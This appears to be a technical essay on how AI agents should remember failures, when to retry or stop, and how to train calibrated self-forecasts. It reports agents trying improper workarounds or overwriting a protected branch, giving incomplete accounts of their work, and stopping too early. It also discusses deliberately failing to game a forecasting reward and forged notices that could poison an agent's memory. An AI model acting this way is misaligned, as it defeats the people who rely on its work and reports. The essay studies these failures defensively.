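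De Kleer gives another reason to keep beliefs that are out. A later justification may bring them back in, along with the conclusions the program had already drawn from them. If the user blocks the network again in the evening, the ban on installing regains its support, and the agent doesn't have to rediscover it through more timeouts.

Where the withdrawal takes place also matters. Tether leaves the stored verdict unchanged and works out its current status each time the agent reads it. When Wang and colleagues wrote the withdrawn status into the store instead, the share of failing objects published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model that maintained the memory then read statuses that had not appeared in any session, and it became worse at recording real failures.

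All of these systems withdraw a conclusion only when something on record undermines a premise. If the user lifts the block and nobody tells the agent, the belief in the block keeps its justification, and so does every rule that depends on it.

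## How long should a failure be remembered?

The simplest protection against an unreported change is to stop relying on a record after a set time. Engineers who build caches have done this for decades, and they have also developed ways to detect or announce changes in the original data.

### Four ways to keep a stored answer current

*Materialized Views*, a chapter of the manual for the PostgreSQL database, gives a simple example. A company records every sale in a table of invoices, and its salespeople want a graph of past sales. To avoid adding up all the invoices each time, the database stores each seller's daily totals in a *materialized view*, a saved result kept with the query that produced it. A scheduled job reruns the query every night.

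If someone corrects an old invoice at ten in the morning, the graph shows the wrong total until that night. The table uses this example to illustrate four methods of limiting such errors.

| Method | In the sales example | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Recalculate the totals every night | Repeats the work even if no invoice has changed | An invoice changes before the totals expire |
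| Version check | Before each use, compare the invoice table's version number with the one saved beside the totals | A check at every use | The table is out of reach, or its version number misses the change |
| Change notice | Recalculate whenever someone changes an invoice | Slower changes, and a list of everything that depends on the invoices | The notice gets lost, or the list is incomplete |
| Lease | For ten seconds, nobody changes an invoice without the graph program's consent | Changes may have to wait | A clock runs at the wrong speed |

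The web combines expiry times with version checks. In *HTTP Caching*, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke define a stored page as fresh while its age is below its lifetime, which the website normally sets. If the website sets none, the cache may estimate one, typically 10% of the time since the page last changed. A page that last changed 50 days ago would then stay fresh for five days. A rough argument for that figure is that if the cache fetched the page at a random moment between two changes, the chance that the page stays unchanged for at least another 10% of the time since its last change is 1/1.1, or about 91%. An agent could apply the same rule to a sandbox setting that has stayed the same for a month, but not to a single timeout, which has no such history.

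A cache can keep an expired page and check whether it is still current by sending its version tag to the website, which replies either "not modified" or with a new page. If the cache can't reach the website, it may sometimes use the old copy unchecked. The website can forbid this where an unchecked copy could do harm, "such as a silently unexecuted financial transaction". Similarly, an agent that can't recheck its old notes could be allowed to rely on one about a search tool but not one about payments.

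Change notices reach only part of the system. When a request to change a page passes through a web cache, that cache marks its copy as invalid, but caches elsewhere keep their old copies. Similarly, a harness handles every change the agent makes but may miss a setting that the user changes in another window.

Gray and Cheriton (1989) describe in *Leases* how the Andrew file system's server notified each computer when a file changed. If the server lost contact with a computer, it let the change go ahead, and that computer could keep using the old file. The designers added a check every ten minutes to limit how long this could last. A memory that relies on notices likewise needs an expiry time in case a notice is lost.

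Gray and Cheriton's own solution was the *lease*, the server's promise not to change a file for a fixed period without the holder's approval. If the holder doesn't respond, the server waits until the lease runs out. A computer that reads a file R times a second under a lease of t seconds has to contact the server only once every 1 + Rt reads. At the 0.864 reads a second they measured, a ten-second lease cut the checking to about a tenth. An unlimited lease would have reduced the server's total traffic by only about 4% more.

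Leases suit things the harness controls, such as files that several agents share, because few users would wait for an agent's consent before changing a sandbox setting. But the formula also applies to failures. Suppose an agent would otherwise try a broken tool once a minute. Remembering the failure for ten minutes prevents 10 of every 11 attempts, or 91%. Remembering it for a day prevents 99.9%, but the agent may avoid a repaired tool for up to a day instead of ten minutes.

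### The internet's rules for remembered failures

The closest existing rules for failure records come from the *domain name system* (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Programs called *resolvers* look up names for many users and cache the answers. They also cache failed lookups, a practice called *negative caching*.

*Negative Caching of DNS Resolution Failures* (Wessels, Carroll and Thomas, 2023), the standard RFC 9520, separates two results that a user might see as the same failure. "This name does not exist" is an informative answer from a working server. A timeout, a refusal or a server error means the resolver failed to find out whether the name exists.

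*Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)* (Andrews, 1998) introduced different time limits for the two results. When a name doesn't exist, the reply includes a limit on how long resolvers may remember this. Andrews advises resolvers to set their own maximum as well, and reports that one to three hours works well while more than a day causes problems. When no useful answer comes, there is no reply to supply a limit, so Andrews set a fixed maximum of five minutes.

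Andrews also required the resolver to store such a failure under the exact name, the type of data and the server's address. The resolver may extend the failure to every query to that address only if the network reported that the server doesn't exist.

By these rules, the agent that wrote "no network access here" treated a failure to find out as an informative answer and applied it far too widely. A reply of "no such package" from the package server would have been informative, but only about that package.

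In 1998, remembering a failure to find out was optional. RFC 9520 made it compulsory in December 2023, with these rules:

- A resolver may send the same query to an unresponsive server at most three times before it treats the server as unresponsive for that query. (It may still try another server, or another way of connecting to the same one.)
- It must then remember the failure for at least one second and at most five minutes, and send no matching queries during that time.
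- If the failure persists, it should wait longer before each new attempt, a practice called *backoff*.

Wessels and colleagues suggest an initial wait of five seconds. If the resolver then doubled the wait after each failure, up to five minutes, it would make 77 attempts during a six-hour outage, compared with about 21,600 if it tried every second. It would also discover the recovery within five minutes.

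The standard cites evidence of what happens without such memory. In 2021, researchers at Verisign, an internet infrastructure company, studied lookups of a domain used by a network of hijacked computers. While the domain's servers worked normally, they received an average of about 50 queries a second. When the researchers made the servers return errors, the rate rose to 60,000. Later that year, Facebook's name servers were unreachable for six hours. Queries to the servers for .com and .net rose from 7,000 to 900,000 a second, although those servers had not failed. Staff at Dyn, another infrastructure company, called a similar surge during a 2016 attack a "retry storm".

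These incidents are good evidence that resolvers should remember failures for a while, but they provide little evidence about whether five minutes is the right maximum. Wessels and colleagues kept that limit from the 1998 rules, and they acknowledge that remembering failures for longer reduces traffic but can delay recovery from brief faults.

One agent that retries an install every few seconds does little harm, but thousands of agents with the same harness might all fail at the same moment and then retry on the same schedule. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that this happened during a Google Cloud outage in June 2025. Restarting systems lacked randomised backoff and overloaded the infrastructure they depended on, which took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve. A harness should add a random amount to each wait. If several of its agents need the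 same service, it can also send a single request for all of them, as some resolvers do for identical queries.

### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is software that blocks calls to a failing service and later tests whether the service has recovered. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard with popularising the idea. In Fowler's example, the breaker counts timeouts and resets the count after any success. After five timeouts in a row, it opens, so every further call returns an error at once without reaching the service. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes and calls go through normally. If it fails, the wait starts again.

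Fowler's first, simpler version has no trial call and stays open until someone resets it, much like a permanent avoidance rule. The trial call reduces over-avoidance by supplying fresh evidence. It should be a harmless call, such as a status request rather than a payment.

A single success may not be enough to show that an unreliable service has recovered. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker closes only after a set number of consecutive successes, and one failure reopens it. A service that answers half of its requests would pass a single trial 50% of the time but three in a row only 12.5% of the time.

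Fowler also suggests different thresholds for different errors, such as ten timeouts but only three failed connections, and points out that some errors shouldn't count. For example, a service that rejects a call because the agent misspelled an argument is still working.

An open breaker can mislead an agent that doesn't know about it. Each blocked call returns an error, but these errors aren't new evidence about the service. An agent that counts them as further failures will become more confident that the service is down, based on the same few timeouts.

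Some package tools also keep hidden records of failures. Maven, a build tool for Java programs, can record both missing packages and failed connections, and Apache Maven's *Interface ResolutionErrorPolicy* gives each its own setting. While a record that a package is missing remains valid, Maven doesn't look for the package again. An old bug report, Apache Maven's *Maven caches missing snapshot dependencies, so further builds fail*, describes a build that needed a new version of a shared package, which Maven couldn't find. Later builds failed without checking the online repository, so they would have failed even if a colleague had published the package in the meantime.

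If the agent in the install example retries at 10:40 and fails again, it should first find out whether the request left the machine. The programmer in the bug report could have forced a new search with a command-line option. But Apache Maven's *Handle differently the "memoized HTTP 404" cached responses*, a later change request, says this option forces Maven to update everything else too. An agent's memory should make it possible to clear one failure without clearing the rest.

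### A retention rule for each cause

An agent can keep a dated observation indefinitely, but it needs to limit how long that observation stops it from trying again. The table lists a suggested rule for each cause of failure. Only the five-minute figure comes from an established standard. The rules are for actions that are safe to try, since a ban on a dangerous action shouldn't lapse just because time has passed.

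| Cause | When the agent may try the same action again |
|---|---|
| Slip in execution | At once if the slip was random; never if the command contains a typo |
| Wrong method | When the code or the requirements have changed, or a stronger model takes over |
| Temporary fault | After a few seconds at first, then after longer waits of up to about five minutes |
| Lasting barrier | When the setting behind it has changed, and otherwise about once a day |
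| Impossible task | When the requirements or the available tools have changed |
| Faulty test | When someone has changed the test |
| Unknown outcome | When the first request has ended and can have no effect, or at once with the original idempotency key |

An agent seldom knows the cause right after a failure, so it can start with the shortest wait that fits the evidence and switch to another rule as it learns more. A temporary fault might have caused the install failure at 10:02, so the agent should plan to retry soon. An install takes longer than a DNS query and each attempt uses tokens, so the agent might retry after one, ten and thirty minutes instead of starting at five seconds. Under the earlier assumptions (a 30% chance of a lasting barrier after the first timeout, and outages that last ten minutes on average), three more failures on that schedule would raise the probability of a barrier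 to nearly 0.9. The agent should then stop retrying on a timer and read the sandbox settings.

If the agent finishes its task before any retry, it could record the timeout, say that the cause is unknown, and add: "Applies to this package server only. Retry any time after 10:03." An agent starting a session at two o'clock would then try the install once. If the server had only been overloaded, the agent gets the library. If the install times out again four hours later, the agent can switch to the rule for lasting barriers.

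### Where the cache analogy breaks down

A cached copy stays correct as long as the original hasn't changed, but a diagnosis may have been wrong from the start. Suppose an install times out because a server is overloaded, but the agent records that "the sandbox blocks the network" and links this note to the version number of the settings file. The file doesn't change, so every version check seems to confirm the false note. A change notice wouldn't help either, because there was never a block to lift. A diagnosis therefore needs an expiry time even when the harness monitors everything it mentions. After it expires, the agent has to test the diagnosis directly, by retrying the install or reading the settings.

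A materialized view is also easier to renew than a note. The database keeps the query that produced the totals, so it can run the query again. A note like "No network access here" doesn't include the command that failed, so a later session may not know what to retry. When the database renews a view, it discards the old contents, according to PostgreSQL's *REFRESH MATERIALIZED VIEW*. This is safe for sales totals because the invoices are still there. But no later attempt can recreate what happened at 10:02, so an agent should keep its old results.

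In *The Agent That Memorized Your Bug*, Pan gives the example of a billing service that returns times in seconds when it should use milliseconds. An agent stores a note to multiply the times by 1,000. The service's developers then fix the bug, but the agent keeps multiplying, so its times are now wrong by a factor of 1,000. Pan argues that there is nothing to fetch again, because the faulty times that the note describes no longer exist.

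The agent can still test the note's prediction, as Pan also recommends, by requesting a time and checking its format. But it may have no reason to do so, because the outdated workaround causes no error message. A circuit breaker wouldn't help either, since it also needs an error to respond to. Pan therefore suggests that workarounds should expire by default, and that developers who fix a bug should ask whether any agent has stored a workaround for it. Such a change notice works only if someone can find the affected notes, so each note should name the service and version it applies to.

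Anyone who can fake a failure can exploit a system that remembers failures. DNS servers can't sign their failure messages, so an attacker can send forged ones to a resolver until it stops querying a working server. Wessels and colleagues regard the danger as limited, because the resolver forgets each failure within five minutes and the attacker has to start again. An agent that writes permanent notes doesn't have this protection. A false shutdown notice on a single web page could stop the agent from using a service in every later session.

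False reports of recovery are also a risk, since a forged notice that a ban is over could lead an agent to do what the ban was meant to prevent. Web caches partly defend against forged notices by not letting a change on one website invalidate stored pages from another. Similarly, a harness could accept notices about the sandbox settings only from the program that controls them, and ignore the same claims in web pages or emails.

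## When should an agent re-check, retry or stop?

An expiry time limits how long an agent can go without retrying a failed action, but it doesn't depend on the downsides and benefits of retrying. An agent that can estimate both can decide case by case whether to retry.

### What a re-check is worth

Suppose a note advises an agent against an action. A *re-check*, a cheap action to find out whether the note still holds, costs *c*. With probability *p* the agent finds that the action now works, which saves it *S*. The re-check therefore pays on average when

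p × S > c

At 10:32, half an hour after the timeout in the install example, *p* is about 0.66 (a 70% chance that the cause was an outage, times a 94% chance that an outage would be over by then). Trying the install takes ten seconds, and the plotting library would save the agent about twenty minutes of drawing the chart by hand. The expected saving is 13 minutes, roughly 80 times as long as the attempt takes. The retry would be worthwhile even if *p* were only 1%, so the agent doesn't need a precise estimate.

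*S* is easier to get wrong. It shrinks as the agent completes more of the chart, and once the chart is finished, the library would save no more time in this session. But if ten later sessions would each lose twenty minutes by following the note, the re-check could save over three hours. An agent that counts only the time saved on its own task will re-check too rarely.

The rule also doesn't cover when to re-check. Ten seconds after the timeout, *p* is only about 1.2%, so a re-check would take ten seconds and save an expected 14. That narrowly passes, but an agent with other work to do should wait, because *p* rises as the outage gets older.

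Waiting doesn't help with a hard task, and each failure lowers *p*. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and success is worth $50, so another attempt is worthwhile only if *p* is above 4%. Under the Beta distribution that roughly fits the BOBA coding results, *p* is 4.5% after five failures and 3.8% after six, so the agent should stop after the sixth.

### When a retry could do harm

A payment that timed out needs another term, because the first request may have gone through. Let *u* be the probability that it has taken effect or still will, and *D* the harm done by paying twice. A retry is worthwhile if

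(1 − u) × S > c + u × D

Suppose a missed payment leads to a $20 late fee, a duplicate costs $100 to recover, and retrying costs almost nothing. If the chance that the first payment went through, *u*, is 0.3, a retry saves an average of $14 in late fees but adds an average of $30 in recovery costs, so the agent shouldn't retry. Retrying would be worthwhile only if *u* were below about 17%.

Looking up the payment before retrying may not help. Suppose half of the payments that eventually take effect are still in progress and don't appear in the lookup. If the agent finds nothing, *u* falls only to 18%, which is still too high to retry. If it finds the payment, it has no reason to retry. Since the agent wouldn't retry in either case, the lookup can't improve this decision. A later lookup could help if the agent waits long enough for any slow payment to appear.

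If the agent reuses the original idempotency key, the term u × D disappears and the agent can retry at once. Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. Setting a time limit to 60 seconds twice has the same effect as setting it once, but adding 30 seconds twice extends the limit by 60 seconds. Tool designers can therefore spare agents a difficult judgement by offering commands that set a value rather than add to it.

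### The same memory can need checking for one action and not another

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to stored beliefs in general. In their example, an agent has stored a shipping address that a user provided sixty days ago, with a confidence of 0.72. The agent can use the address without checking it when sending routine printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The memory is identical in both cases, so a score based only on its age, source and confidence can't distinguish them.

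They prove that as the cost of a mistake rises, the best choice can change from acting to checking first, and then to declining without a check. For example, suppose there is a 28% chance that a shipping address is wrong, a check costs $1 and is right 90% of the time, and declining to ship costs $10.

| Cost of shipping to a wrong address | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under $17 | Ship without checking |
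| $17 to $206 | Check, and ship only if the check confirms the address |
| Over $206 | Decline without checking |

In the last row, the check isn't worth paying for because even after it confirms the address, there is still a 4% chance that the address is wrong, which is too high for such a valuable item. If checks were always right, the agent should check for any loss above about $14.

A check is valuable only if some result would change what the agent does, which is why the payment lookup was worthless. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent can't value a check by how much it reduces the expected loss from an action it will take anyway, because good results lower that loss, bad results raise it, and the changes cancel on average.

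Before an agent carries out a planned action, the AMV-Guard system lists the facts the action depends on and estimates how likely each stored fact is to be wrong. It then runs the check with the highest expected value, updates the probabilities and chooses again. If no single check is worth running, it looks for a useful pair. For instance, sending a message may require both a correct phone number and a working connection, and confirming only one might not make it safe to proceed. In one test, looking for pairs raised the share of safe actions that the system let through from 17% to 100%.

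The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated set of tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. Wang and colleagues altered some of the facts behind the agent's memories and ran 640 cases three times.

| Policy | Harmful actions approved, as a share of cases | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 67% | 0 | 68% |
| Check everything | 24% | 1.98 | 75% |
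| Static version of the system | 0% | 1.84 | 72% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 74% |

Checking everything still let some harmful actions through, probably because the cases included unreliable checks and facts that no check covered. AMV-Guard approved no harmful actions and spent a third less on checks than the static version. When Wang and colleagues also counted mistakes in the agent's plan, which AMV-Guard doesn't evaluate, harm occurred in 7% of all cases.

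Another test kept the action and the memory the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard checked none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones.

The central decision method had weaker results in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. It approved a harmful action in 8% of cases, and the agent completed 28% of tasks, compared with 30.5% under the static version and 35.5% with no checks. The system also can't check a fact that it failed to list, and someone has to tell it how bad each kind of mistake would be. Judging how bad a mistake would be is easy when an agent is deciding whether to repeat a payment, but it may be the hardest part when the agent is deciding whether to change a shared file.

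### The harm from one wrong record, and from deleting it

A single record can strongly affect what an agent does. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 coding cases in which GPT-5.6-Sol planned from stored records. The study varied whether one record was correct, wrong or absent and kept everything else the same. In one example, an outdated record lists a project branch as unprotected, so the agent tries to overwrite the branch's history, which the project's rules now forbid.

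| Record | Correct and safe outcomes | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the incorrect record prevented most of the unsafe actions but seldom made the task succeed, because the agent still lacked the information it needed. Deleting a record of a failed attempt may often do less harm, since a task is less likely to depend on it, but the agent may then have to rediscover a real obstacle.

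StateWise looks for records worth checking by removing or changing one at a time and asking the model to plan again. If the proposed action stays the same, the record probably doesn't affect it (*S* = 0 in the re-check rule). If the action changes, StateWise inspects the workspace or asks the developer, saves any correction alongside the old record, and has the agent make a new plan.

It scored higher than the agent did with a correct record, so repairing the record can't explain the whole gain. Some of the gain may come from asking the developer questions, and the researchers simulated the developer's answers. Each test also contained only one faulty record.

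Just reminding the agent to inspect the workspace was much less effective. On a separate set of 150 cases with wrong records, the reminded agent inspected the workspace in 105 and got 42% of all 150 right, compared with 89% for StateWise. This fits the earlier finding that agents rarely look up the ban blocking their best option. They need help choosing what to check as well as reminders to check.

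### Do agents stop once they have the evidence?

Sometimes an agent has done all the checking it needs and should stop trying. Chen and colleagues built ImpasseBench to test whether agents stop when they should. They took 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced twelve kinds of fault, each requiring a particular response.

| Type of fault | Kinds | Example | What the agent should do |
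|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | 6 | The file system is read-only | Report that it needs outside help |
| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Save the useful changes and say they are untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The sandbox rejects two calls, then recovers | Retry and continue |
| Mismatched task | 1 | The reported bug is already absent | Check, and report the mismatch |

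Eight models produced 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. For every fault except the temporary ones, the researchers defined what evidence an agent needs to identify the problem. To establish that it lacks permission to change the source code, the agent must have an edit refused, and must also either see that another user owns the files or have an attempt to change the permissions refused. For a missing package, it must see the import error and a failed attempt to install or download the package. A program then found the step in each run at which the agent had met the standard.

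When a barrier was lasting, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to recognize this, on average by about step 7.5. Yet 33.5% of runs continued until they ran out of steps, even though all of them already had that evidence. In the runs that Chen and colleagues used to compare timing, agents made an average of 39 more tool calls after they had enough evidence. By then, another attempt had close to no chance of working, so it was almost never worth the effort.

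The agents could already stop honestly by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with an extra tool for asking a human and instructions to use it for lasting barriers the agent couldn't fix. The table shows the results at lasting barriers.

| Model | Ran out of steps without the tool | Ran out of steps with it | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
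| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 26% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 14% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% | 12% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 1% | Under 1% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 94% |

Among pairs of runs that both gathered enough evidence, the share that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% without the tool to 6.7% with it, and the average number of further calls fell from 39 to 17.5. The agents took just as long to gather the evidence, so the change was in what they did with it. The share of these runs in which agents tried improper workarounds after gathering the evidence also fell, from 3.9% to 0.7%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

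Stopping on time didn't depend only on coding ability. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved the fewest tasks when there was no fault, but it almost never ran out of steps, because it usually submitted its work as unverified. The tool didn't help with every barrier. When another user owned the source files, it raised the share of runs that ended properly from 18% to 73%. The fault closest to the install example was a missing package that the agent couldn't install. In that case, the share went from 44% to 40% with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

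Making it easier to stop caused a few agents to stop too early. In ten of the 816 runs with a temporary sandbox fault and the tool, the agent asked for help without having fixed anything, although the sandbox would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra and one was by Kimi K2.5. They made up only about 1% of the total, but Terra's success rate across both temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%.

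Real temporary faults are harder to recognise. In ImpasseBench, three failures in a row count as enough evidence that the sandbox is permanently lost, however close together they are. Chen and colleagues describe their thresholds as rules for the experiment, not limits on useful retries. Outside the benchmark, an agent should space out its retries before it asks for help with a lost connection.

Because Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom used the tool, the researchers also added a monitor that detected telling combinations of errors and then reminded the model to review what it could still do. On 102 new tasks, this raised the rate of requests for help at lasting barriers from 16% to 43%. When a script then removed the barrier, the agent solved 22% of the tasks, compared with 8% without the monitor. Its results on tasks without a fault barely changed.

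A request for help is also a failure record that someone else has to act on. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as a judge, rated 74% of the requests sufficient. Nearly all of them described the barrier and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already changed or tested.

### Is it ever rational to hold out against the evidence?

ImpasseBench counts persistence at a lasting barrier as a mistake, but people often admire those who persist after repeated failures. Philosophers disagree about whether such people can also be rational about their chances of success.

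Morton and Paul (2019) point out in *Grit* that people often give up because setbacks lower their confidence. A doctoral student may read each journal rejection as evidence that she lacks ability. If she switched careers whenever another one looked more promising, she would rarely finish anything long and difficult. Morton and Paul therefore argue that committing to a goal can raise a person's *evidential threshold*, the strength of new evidence she needs before she changes her belief about her chances. After one terrible grade, a student might rule out a subject she was only considering, but not a subject she had already decided to study.

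Evidentialists object that beliefs should depend only on evidence, and that the usefulness of confidence isn't evidence of success. If the student and a neutral observer have the same evidence, they should give her the same chance of success. This relies on the *uniqueness thesis*, which *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* defines as the claim that a body of evidence never permits more than one attitude to a proposition.

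Morton and Paul accept that usefulness is no reason to believe something, but they reject uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence permits only one reasonable response. They argue that evidence about a long project is often inconclusive, because other people's success rates don't settle whether this student will succeed, and her abilities may improve. When several ways of responding to the evidence are reasonable, she may adopt the one that best protects her from giving up too soon. She should still use the rejections to change how she works, and if they keep coming she must eventually lower her confidence sharply. Her commitment also doesn't change the weight of the evidence she already had.

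Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, replies that this last condition strangely leaves more room for grit the less someone thought about the odds before committing. Marušić thinks what matters is how far success depends on the person's own efforts. A gambler at a slot machine might have the same odds as the student, but has no reason to be more hopeful than an observer, because effort can't affect the machine. Marušić also distinguishes grit from repeating the same thing and expecting a different outcome. By that standard, an agent's continued attempts to produce the chart after giving up on the install could count as grit, but a repetition loop would not.

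An AI agent can often persist without raising its threshold. Under the re-check rule, if success is worth more than twenty times the cost of an attempt, the agent should try even at a 5% chance of success, and it can honestly report that chance as 5%. If it raised its threshold, the probabilities it reports would fall too slowly after failures, and a user who relied on them might pay for too many attempts. Morton and Paul's argument is stronger for people, who often try less hard when they lose confidence.

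They also limit it to people who can bear the consequences of failing. A student with little money who stays in a course and fails it may lose the funding for her degree, so she may do better to stay alert to early signs of trouble. Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, objects that some people in difficult circumstances need more resilience. For someone with an addiction, a record of failed attempts casts doubt on every new one, and a person who gives that record too much weight may never recover. AI agents face a similar danger from the hot stove effect, since an agent that stops trying gets no new results. That danger is a reason to include the value of new evidence in *S*, but it doesn't make the next attempt more likely to succeed.

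## Can agents be trained to judge their own record accurately?

The rules for re-checking and stopping both depend on *p*, the chance that the next attempt will succeed. An agent that estimates *p* badly will retry or stop at the wrong times, even if it applies the rules perfectly. Training should therefore teach the agent to state the probability that a particular attempt will succeed, given the failure record, and to adjust it by the right amount after each failure.

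How much a failed retry of the install should lower the agent's forecast depends on when the agent retries. Under the earlier assumptions, a retry that fails ten seconds after the first timeout should lower the forecast for 10:32 only from 66% to 65%. But if the agent first retries at 10:32 and fails, it should give another attempt half an hour later only about an 11% chance of success.

### How the Brier score rewards honesty

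The usual way to grade such forecasts is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If the agent states a probability *q*, and *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, its score is (*q* − *Y*)², and lower scores are better.

Suppose an attempt has a true chance of 0.4. An agent that says 0.9 scores 0.01 if the attempt succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, which averages 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. An agent that says 0.4 averages 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. No other answer does better, because for a true chance *p* the average score is

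p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, and the second is a penalty for stating anything other than *p*. Some other reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. If the score were the absolute difference between *q* and *Y*, and *p* were 0.4, stating 0.4 would give an average score of 0.48, while stating 0 would give a better one, 0.40. The agent would therefore learn to state 0 whenever failure was more likely than success.

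An agent can influence the outcome it predicts, unlike a weather forecaster. If training rewarded only a low Brier score, the agent could fail on purpose, predict a 0% chance of success and get a perfect score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy by Damani and colleagues, who give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. An agent that reports its true chance of success, *p*, then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², so raising its chance of success always raises its expected reward.

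The logarithmic score also rewards honesty, but its penalties have no upper limit, and it would again give the agent a reason to fail deliberately. At *p* = 0.4, an honest agent would expect 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 points, and it could get 0 by failing on purpose.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that if training changes the agent's actions as well as its forecasts, a better score may come from the changed actions rather than better judgement. The paper therefore uses its score to train forecasts only while the agent's behaviour stays fixed.

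Two other measures help explain a bad Brier score. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates among forecasts of similar confidence. *AUROC*, which measures ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that always states its overall success rate has almost no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its forecasts can't help it choose between attempts.

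### How well do models forecast their own success?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

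The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine job offers in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Its earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the prompt.

Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn much more, while others, such as GPT-4.1, hardly changed. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about half of the offers, the ideal rate. But its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious in general rather than better at predicting which tasks it would fail. All the models still predicted they would succeed more than half the time.

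The models' choices were roughly rational given these mistaken estimates. Each model usually accepted an offer when its stated probability was above a threshold, and the thresholds were somewhat cautious. This is encouraging for training because an agent that learns to forecast better may also choose better. The prompt did help, though, by telling models that a failed contract meant they had been overconfident and should be more careful.

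In the third experiment, models updated their forecasts after every tool call on 499 software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length did no better than the others.

Newer models are still overconfident on difficult work. The table shows results from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which models judged finished repairs by agents running on the same model. It also includes one result from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), in which a model forecast its success before trying open problems in mathematics.

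| Model | Task | Average forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Software repair | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repair | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repair | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The last row probably exaggerates the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose the conjectures itself, keeping only those it gave at least a 50% chance, and a model that picks the conjectures it rates highest also tends to pick the ones it overrates most. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. Its ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

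The gap is smaller in some other tests. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found in *Blind Spots* that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 percentage points, compared with 22 to 41 for two much smaller models. On the 200 items of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.14 on the same benchmark, but 0.37 when it judged software repairs. A model that is fairly well calibrated on one kind of task may therefore be badly calibrated as an agent.

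Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts partway through each repair. Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But its confidence fell by almost as much in runs that would fail as in runs that would succeed, so the drop did not help tell them apart.

### Rewarding forecasts against outcomes

The most direct training method is to reward accurate forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the household tasks in ALFWorld. The model made six attempts at each training task, and with every action it stated the probability *q* that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward for each forecast was based on 1 − (*q* − *Y*)², where *Y* was 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The model also received a reward for completing the task.

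Hathidara tried four versions of this reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.04 and 0.05. Most of that improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and an agent that predicted a 5.7% chance of success at every step would also have had a Brier score of about 0.05.

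The forecasts from the first three steps show more clearly what the agent learned. Their AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The success rate among the most confident tenth rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks, so it had not improved its forecasts by failing on purpose.

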